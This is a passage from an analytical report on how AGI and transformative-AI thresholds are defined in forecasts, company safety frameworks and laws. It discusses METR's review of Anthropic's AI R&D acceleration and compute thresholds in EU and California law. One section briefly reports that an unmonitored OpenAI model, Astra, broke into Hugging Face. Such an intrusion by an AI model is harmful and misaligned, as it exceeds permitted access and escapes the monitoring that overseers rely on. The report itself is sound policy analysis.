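These figures are medians. At both dates, respondents thought dramatic change was more likely than AI vastly better than people, so many of them must have thought the change could happen without such AI. They also expected AI to take decades to go from human level to far beyond it, much longer than the AI Futures Project forecasts. But HLMI is already a high starting point, since it requires machines to outperform workers at everything. The answers are therefore a reason to expect dramatic change before superintelligence, but they provide little evidence on whether AI at the level of a typical expert would be enough to cause it.

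### A 15% rise in world output

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 89 experts made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. One question was whether world output in any year before 2100 would be more than 15% above its previous annual high. In a survey after the tournament, the institute defined transformative AI by the same condition.

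The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, roughly the recent rate, and in about five years at 15%. The comparison with the previous peak prevents a recovery from counting as a transformation. If a war cut output from 100 to 80 and output then grew by 20% in a year, it would reach only 96, still below the previous peak. The condition is also much stricter than the comparison with the industrial revolution behind the word "transformative", because that revolution took effect over many decades and never raised world output by anything like 15% in a year.

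Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts with the institute, gives the following medians.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| Output 15% above its previous peak (tournament) | 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or causes equally profound change (later survey) | 2070 | 13% | 25% |
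| Output 15% above its previous peak, described as "transformative AI" (later survey) | 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |
| Output 15% above its previous peak, with no mention of AI (later survey) | 2100 | 3% | 10% |

The last two rows contradict each other, because both groups gave a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, and anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The label "transformative AI" seems to have made the same growth rate sound more likely. Economic definitions are therefore open to the kind of framing effect that Grace and colleagues found for tasks and occupations, even though this one refers to a published statistic.

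The superforecasters thought it quite likely that Bostrom would say this century that AGI exists, and very unlikely that output would ever jump by 15%. Few people answered the question about Bostrom (at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts), and they may have expected him to apply an easy standard. The survey's definition of AGI is much harder to meet, because AI must be able to replace all human labour or change the world just as much. If only AI of that kind could cause 15% growth, the medians for 2070 would imply that, if such AI exists by then, the probability that it has also caused that growth is about 29% according to superforecasters (3.8 divided by 13) and 64% according to experts (16 divided by 25). The two groups disagreed about both when very capable AI would arrive and what it would do to the economy.

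Results since then have favoured the experts on the second point. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute checked 38 questions whose answers were known and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The AI questions were about test scores, so the superforecasters could still be right about growth.

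### An expert panel that votes on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, whose members answer new questions every month. In April and May 2026, they forecast when AGI would arrive (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

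The panel defines its threshold relative to experts, with unusually exact conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It can cost no more than five times as much as human labour, the same limit that Greenblatt set for TED-AI. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so better tools can't raise the standard later. The 90th percentile is also where the expert level begins on DeepMind's scale.

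Testing a system against the top tenth of every office profession would be very expensive, and the institute doesn't propose to do it. Instead, it counts the forecast as having come true when more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists. Polling the panel costs little and always produces an answer, but the date then depends on when experts become convinced and on who is on the panel at the time. A company could have such a system for a year or more before a majority had seen enough of it to agree.

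The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates assume agreement, they are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Someone who held the median view on every point would give the panel a 40% chance of agreeing by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

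A footnote in the institute's own article gives a second definition, which requires a commercial system to do better than the best human at nearly all work tasks that aren't physical. A system better than nine-tenths of lawyers but worse than the best one would meet the condition in the main text and fail the one in the footnote. The two definitions differ by the whole gap between expert and superhuman performance, so panellists who relied on different ones were forecasting different events.

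The experts also placed AI on statistician Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

The top two levels thus also put the chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040 at 35%. The chance that the panel will agree on AGI by 2039 is only about 20% (a quarter of 80%). The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform society before it outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly everything, or at least before their colleagues accept that it does. If they are right, this expert-relative threshold is too high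 to serve as a warning.

An earlier question to the panel shows how a forecast of votes can be mistaken for a probability. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually pick each description as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to pick "rapid". Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that this does not mean a 23% chance of rapid progress, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning. The institute then changed its wording.

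### Lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, avoids votes by defining "weak" and "strong" AGI through lists of capabilities. The tournament had a question of the same type, about a single system that would have to meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it
- answer questions well in many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
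- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

Superforecasters expected such a system in 2060 and experts in 2046.

Only the Turing test compares AI with people, and those people don't have to be experts. The forecasting group Samotsvety uses a version of the test that is closer to an expert-relative threshold. In it, the AI competes against a person in the top 5%, who can also consult specialists. In January 2023 the group gave a 31% chance that AI would pass this version by 2030.

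A list of requirements is easier to check than a claim about all professions, but a system can fall short of the threshold by failing a single item. Some Metaculus questions also require robotics, so a system that had automated all office work could still fail because it lacked physical dexterity. The site's median forecast for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five types of expert and found that all had shortened but none seemed especially reliable.

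### The economic Turing test

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes defining transformative AI by employers' hiring decisions. As Fletcher and Khan explain, an AI agent passes the "economic Turing test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. By his definition, transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. *Economic Turing Test* adds that testers could use a representative basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to compare prices between countries.

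Weighting jobs by pay can change the result a great deal. Suppose a town has 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 each and 40 programmers who earn $120,000 each. The cleaners earn $1.8 million in total and the programmers earn $4.8 million. AI that passed only as a programmer would cover 40% of the jobs but 73% of the pay, so it would be transformative for this town by Mann's standard. AI that passed only as a cleaner would not meet that standard, even though it would cover 60% of the jobs.

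The AI is compared with whoever else the employer could have hired, usually ordinary practitioners. Under Mann's threshold, AI therefore becomes transformative by matching experts, and there is no need to identify the best person in the world. The threshold resembles the part of Karnofsky's 2016 definition about AI that can do work worth more than half of all wages. The employer's decision also reflects abilities that separate tests leave out, such as whether the AI remembers last week's instructions.

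Hiding the AI's identity is meant to remove prejudice, but it is hard to do. An agent that writes a 40-page report in three minutes is obviously an AI, and slowing it down would hide one of its main advantages. The result also depends on the trial's length. A worker who is excellent for a month may make a ruinous mistake in the second year, and AI agents with poor long-term memory would do much better in a short trial than a long one.

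The economic Turing test measures what AI can do. AI could pass the test for half of all jobs even if licensing laws, contracts or habit kept employers from using it in most of them. Mann also suggests an indicator of actual effects, world economic growth above about 10% a year. The tournament's threshold is 15%, so a year of 12% growth would count as transformative by Mann's indicator but not by the tournament's.

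Companies have also used profit as a threshold. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Accountants could verify that figure fairly easily, but a company could reach it by selling advertisements alongside a mediocre chatbot, or miss it because rivals sold equally good AI for less.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the panel's first paper, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They mean that it may eventually matter as much as electricity but will take decades to spread because institutions adapt slowly. On this view, when AI outperforms experts on a test has little to do with when it changes the economy.

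In a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and labour, Tawil describes a "patient" camp with similar expectations. It expects basic limits of current AI to slow progress, and unreliable output and the work of reorganising companies to slow adoption. An "alarmed" camp expects larger models, heavy investment and self-improving AI to keep raising AI's usefulness, and expects companies to adopt it with little trouble.

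The patient camp's claim about technical limits looks weaker after the mathematical results of 2026, but its claim about adoption doesn't depend on those limits. Whether its AI is as good as a typical doctor or better than every doctor, a hospital has to train staff, settle who is liable for errors and get approval from regulators.

Many economists seem to expect moderate progress in AI by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The economists gave a 47% chance that a moderate scenario would best describe 2030 and a 14% chance that a rapid scenario would, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

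Even in the rapid scenario, the experts in the study expected American growth of about 4% a year by 2050, compared with a usual long-run forecast of 1.7%. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or some ten million jobs. Those would be serious changes, but the United States has had 4% growth before, and that rate is far below the tournament's 15%.

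The experts in this study disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. A better test of whether AI had surpassed human experts in a field would therefore help mostly with the smaller disagreement, about timing, and hardly at all with the one about economic effects.

### Measuring effects or measuring capability

Economic thresholds are attractive because they concern what people care about. If world output rose by 15% in a year, few would deny that something enormous had happened. But statisticians publish output figures after the year is over and revise them later, which is too late for anyone who needs to prepare. AI can cross a capability threshold years earlier, but that may turn out to be a false alarm.

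Laws can also prevent an economic threshold from being met, however capable the AI is. If every prescription needs a human doctor's signature, an AI that diagnoses better than all doctors will add little to output. If a government used economic growth as its trigger for regulating AI, laws like this would delay the regulation, even if the same AI could already help someone make a weapon.

Economic output is also an incomplete measure of change. As AI makes a service such as translation nearly free, that service becomes a smaller part of the economy, and further improvements in it barely affect growth. Disasters caused by AI shrink the economy, so they lower this measure of change when they should raise it.

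Capability thresholds can be far too strict. Hadshar's summary quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who considers high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a stronger condition than transformative AI because machines could transform the economy by complementing workers instead of replacing them. If AI let each chemist at a drug company do ten times as much work, the company would change greatly long before AI could do every chemist's job alone.

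Sarma and colleagues suggest indicators that fall between a test score and a growth rate. For example, they say governments should reconsider their plans if AI largely automates more than half of AI research. This share reflects how AI is used inside a real organisation, and it could rise well before national output does. AI companies are best placed to measure it, but they may not want to publish it because it could help competitors or attract regulators.

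## Company safety policies and laws

AI companies already track how much AI contributes to their own research, because some duties in their safety policies depend on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set thresholds for AI that does AI research, the field in which Karnofsky's feedback loop would start. Some of these thresholds compare AI with the company's staff, and others are based on how fast the company's models improve. Legislators have mostly based their laws on the computing power used to train a model instead, although several proposals also try to define superintelligence by comparison with people.

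### Three companies' thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each dangerous ability the company tracks. For "AI self-improvement", a model reaches High when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model could meet this threshold without being able to do an engineer's whole job, if it helped researchers as much as such an assistant would.

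OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough to meet that definition. The "leading indicator" is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The "lagging indicator" is that models improve by a whole generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

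The leading indicator sets its threshold at the superhuman end of the gap between expert and superhuman performance, but it doesn't specify which scientists the agent must beat or at which parts of research. An agent that used experiments more efficiently than experts, as Claude did in TasteVal, but chose poor problems would be hard for OpenAI's judges to classify. The lagging indicator is much easier to check, but it applies only after research has been running at five times its old speed for months.

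Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the first as a model able to do the work of the company's whole research and engineering staff for a comparable price, and the second as a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

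The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar pair of thresholds. The company crosses one when its use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other when AI can fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at roughly the same total cost.

| Threshold | What AI is compared with | What crossing it triggers |
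|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | a mid-career research engineer | stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | a research scientist, or the pace of 2024 | a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, replacing staff | all its research scientists and engineers | work towards published safety goals |
| Anthropic, faster progress | the pace without much help from AI | the same |
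| Google DeepMind, faster progress | the historical pace | stronger security and a review of safety before wide use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | any team of AI researchers at Google | the same, with stricter security |

The comparison groups range from one assistant to a company's whole research staff. Most of the thresholds that involve people require AI only to equal them. OpenAI's is the exception because it requires a superhuman research scientist. It also has the most burdensome consequence, since OpenAI must stop work when it declares the threshold crossed. That gives the company a strong reason to read "superhuman" narrowly, and its own leaders make the decision, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

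Anthropic's policy has milder consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, crossing the automated research threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Zinner's examples include recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems, and testing models systematically for hidden misalignment. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not commit to following them alone. Admitting to crossing such a threshold places a fairly small burden on a company, which makes honest reporting more likely but also makes the report less consequential.

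### From job titles to rates of progress

Anthropic's March 2025 policy set one threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company, and a higher threshold at a dramatic acceleration of progress. The current policy has dropped the entry-level criterion. The only remaining criterion that compares AI with people requires it to replace the entire research staff, and Anthropic has since used the acceleration criterion instead.

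Judging whether AI could replace a colleague had already proved difficult. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier work by METR had shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. METR also objected that the overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

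That last objection is serious for any threshold based on replacing a person, because AI could completely change a company's research without replacing anyone. Measuring the pace of research would detect that change.

The pace of AI progress is also hard to define. The first version of the new threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and reworded the definition to specify the rate of progress. Anthropic called the change minor, but the two readings differ greatly because researchers' labour is only one of the things that make AI better.

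Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, provides a simple way to see how far. AI improves because companies train it with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each contributes half of normal progress. If *g* is how many times faster the methods improve, total progress runs at

*A* = 0.5 + 0.5*g*

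times its old rate. New methods in turn need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, by a factor of *L*, then *g* is the square root of *L*.

Doubling researchers' productivity makes *L* equal to 2, so methods improve about 1.41 times as fast and total progress is only about 21% faster. Doubling the rate of total progress requires *g* to be 3, and therefore *L* to be 9. On this model, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall far short of Anthropic's threshold.

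OpenAI still describes its targets by human roles. It aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI considered the goal met by its own metrics. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while the researcher would set its own questions and need less supervision. The titles therefore describe different levels of independence, and an AI "intern" may already be better at mathematics than everyone who directs it.

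OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. By that count, AI agents account for about three-quarters of the days worked. The ratio measures effort rather than progress, since agents can spend a day on useless work.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the first OpenAI model to meet a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity. That threshold concerns whether a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human intervention, and it includes no comparison with people.

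The framework did influence OpenAI's actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and suspended its largest training run in August, once it suspected that Astra might be at the threshold. OpenAI also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing power.

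OpenAI had underestimated what an unreleased model could do, so it was not monitoring the model when it broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A threshold gives no protection until somebody notices that a model is near it. OpenAI announced in the same month that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer suited the systems it was building, but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

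The cybersecurity threshold seems to have been easier to apply than "superhuman research scientist" would be. Testers don't need to recruit the world's best hackers to count the flaws a model finds and check that each attack works. The comparison with people comes earlier, when OpenAI decides which systems count as well protected, because those are the systems human attackers have struggled to break into.

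### How Anthropic met its threshold

In 2026, Anthropic applied a threshold based on acceleration. Under its policy, the pace of progress has doubled when one year brings what would normally have taken two. Anthropic must compare the new pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can meet the threshold if it either observes or expects the doubling.

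Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The company was fairly confident that things other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR had access to the unredacted report and disagreed with how the public version presented the evidence. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, the unredacted figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

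No available measure of AI progress is accurate to within 2%, so a figure of 1.97 cannot establish whether the true value is above or below 2.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Based on ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the research and development work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February.

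The 26% figure would imply only a small acceleration if people did all the other work as before. In Kwa's model, automating 26% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. But AI also speeds up work that people lead. A researcher who designs an experiment and has Claude write and run the code still leads the work, but finishes it much faster than before. AI can therefore already be responsible for most of the speed-up while leading well under half of the work.

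### METR's assessment in November

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free.

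The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of benchmarks and methods, and only 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

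The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. If an index rose by an average of 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, the acceleration is 1.9. But if the fastest sustained progress before AI began to help had been 12 points a year, Anthropic's policy would also require that rate as a baseline, which would give an acceleration of less than 1.6. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

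METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It was less confident about late 2025, when other factors probably contributed more. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

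This is the clearest case so far of AI changing the pace of research before it could replace the researchers. Even the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's staff when the company released it in November. A government that waited for AI to match a whole research staff would have missed the doubling, which suggests that full replacement comes too late to serve as a first warning. Comparisons with experts are still useful, since a test like TasteVal can show which parts of the work AI has taken over.

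Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reported that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be useful to its rivals. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

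### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its position changed across the three versions of its securities filing that Zinner compared. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and said elsewhere in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and said it based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, not on observations of its existing models.

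The day before, in the document accompanying Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document judged only Mythos 5.2, while the filing took in the progress that Anthropic expected from later models.

The policy sensibly allows expectations to count. Benchmark scores reflect the quality of research done several months earlier, so a company that waits for them learns about an acceleration after much of it has happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

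Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read its public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She estimates that for total progress to double, labour must have become four to nine times as productive at the start. The easiest discoveries then run out faster than before, so labour productivity has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to a factor of about ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

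Her factor of ten means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, a bigger gain than having ten colleagues. The calculation uses the simple model of labour and computing power described above, and she calls the result very uncertain. Its agreement with the staff's reports is weaker support than it looks, because METR had earlier doubted whether people can judge this at all. If she is right, a threshold of twofold progress sounds modest but would involve a very large change in how research is done.

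There was also disagreement about what these figures imply. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating from them leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But the public evidence mostly comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest, and one year of faster progress is a short record for projecting the next.

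The threshold gave some warning, which the company made public, but it was much less successful at producing agreement. Within about a week, Anthropic said it had met the threshold only on the basis of expectations, while Cotra concluded from METR's public report that it had been met on the basis of observations. The policy sets the number at two but lets the company choose the index, the baseline and how much evidence is enough.

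### What the EU and California count

Anthropic told investors about its threshold because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose important risks. The main laws written specifically for advanced AI instead apply to a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computing power, measured in arithmetic operations, to train it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines on how to count the operations. The guidelines also treat 10²³ operations as a sign that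 a model that produces text, speech, images or video is general-purpose.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer can estimate the number before training begins. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

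6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Two accountants with the same records would agree on this without needing to know what the model can do.

The EU's AI Act uses computing power as a stand-in for ability by presuming that models trained with enough of it have "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the comparison is with other AI models rather than with people. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

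Computing power determines which developers SB 53 covers, but a comparison with human experts helps define the catastrophes the law is meant to prevent. One is an incident in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion.

### Defining superintelligence in law

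American bills have compared AI with people more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI and advise Congress on the possibility of "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that works autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

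The bill's definition only requires AI to match people, which is a low standard for superintelligence. AI that equals people in most domains is what most researchers call AGI, and it would fall well short of the tens of thousands of coordinated experts in DeepMind's later report. The bill also doesn't specify which people or which domains, so a court would find the definition hard to apply. Its sponsors seem to have been aware of this difficulty, because they determined which systems developers must submit for testing by a threshold that can be calculated, 10²⁶ operations, instead of by the definition.

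The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, sets a higher standard. Its introduction describes the target as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

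Read literally, this wording prohibits only AI that exceeds people by a significant margin, so AI that was slightly better than everyone at everything would fall outside it. Nobody could enforce a ban at that point anyway, because a developer would have to build the system before anyone could test it. A working ban would need an earlier trigger, such as the amount of computing power or the share of AI research that AI performs. The statement is a demand rather than a statute, so it did not need to specify one.

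By December 2026 members of Congress had made several newer proposals, none yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. This would leave the hardest decision to officials rather than the statute, and they could change a test when it became out of date. The most unusual proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Like Anthropic's policy, it covers the pace of improvement as well as the level of capability, and officials would face the same disputes over indexes and baselines.

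The word "superintelligence" has become less useful in US federal policy because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A federal memo may therefore use the term for something as simple as a spam filter. Any future law about AI far beyond human ability will have to define the term carefully or use another one.

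### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Contracts have the same problem as statutes, and the best-known example is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In its early form, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that preceded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that it had reached AGI.

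Fletcher and Khan point out that such a clause changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same. It may reward them for delaying, being vague about what a system can do, or gradually shifting the definition. Outsiders can also have an interest in how AGI is defined. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two related models had already achieved a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Microsoft's right to use them would have been in doubt. Few people now think GPT-4 was close to AGI, but the definition was loose enough for a lawyer to argue that it qualified.

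The companies later moved the decision from the board to an independent panel of experts, which would have been fairer. Since April 2026, their contract has instead used fixed dates, which require no panel and apply whatever AI can do by then. Both companies had excellent lawyers and privileged access to the models, and they preferred a threshold unrelated to capability.

### Why statutes use what can be counted

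Legislators have good reasons to make a similar choice. A company facing a fine is entitled to know in advance whether the law applies to it, and it can calculate the size of a training run months before the model exists. To find out whether the model outperforms experts, it would have to train the model, recruit the experts and run the comparison. It would also have an incentive to recruit exceptionally good experts, or to test the model without the tools it needs to do its best work. OpenAI has since proposed basing limits on perplexity, which has some of the same advantages because a computer can calculate it without comparing the model to people.

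Computing power measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. A small model trained only on biological data might be more dangerous in a laboratory than a large one trained on novels. Companies can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which doesn't increase the computing power used to train it.

Better methods also make the threshold less effective. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds every year. After just over two years, a developer could produce it with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. If methods began to improve two and a half times as fast, which is within Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ in about ten months. The acceleration that companies' policies are supposed to detect would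 therefore make the laws' thresholds obsolete sooner.

This matters less for the largest developers, which keep spending more on training and so stay above the threshold. Those that escape it are a step behind, with models as capable as last year's best, so its importance depends on how dangerous those models were. Legislators can also revise the numbers. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

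A more durable arrangement is to use a countable threshold to determine who must run tests, and the test results to determine what happens next. SB 53 does this in part. It requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own policies. A company's comparison with a research engineer, or its estimate of how fast its models improve, can therefore gain some legal force without being written into the law. But the company still chooses the threshold, and it may replace an inconvenient one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

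## OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

The thresholds in company policies and laws mostly determine when a developer has to take more care. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using a comparison with people as a ceiling instead, which AI companies would agree not to pass until they had adequate safeguards. They had begun to consider such limits in 2023, when they thought AI might overtake experts within a decade.

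### From a forecast to a ceiling

OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out their early views in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023. They suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. They also wanted an international body, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, with weaker models exempt.

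The three founders suggested that inspectors could track computing power and energy use, but did not explain how to measure a year's growth in capability.

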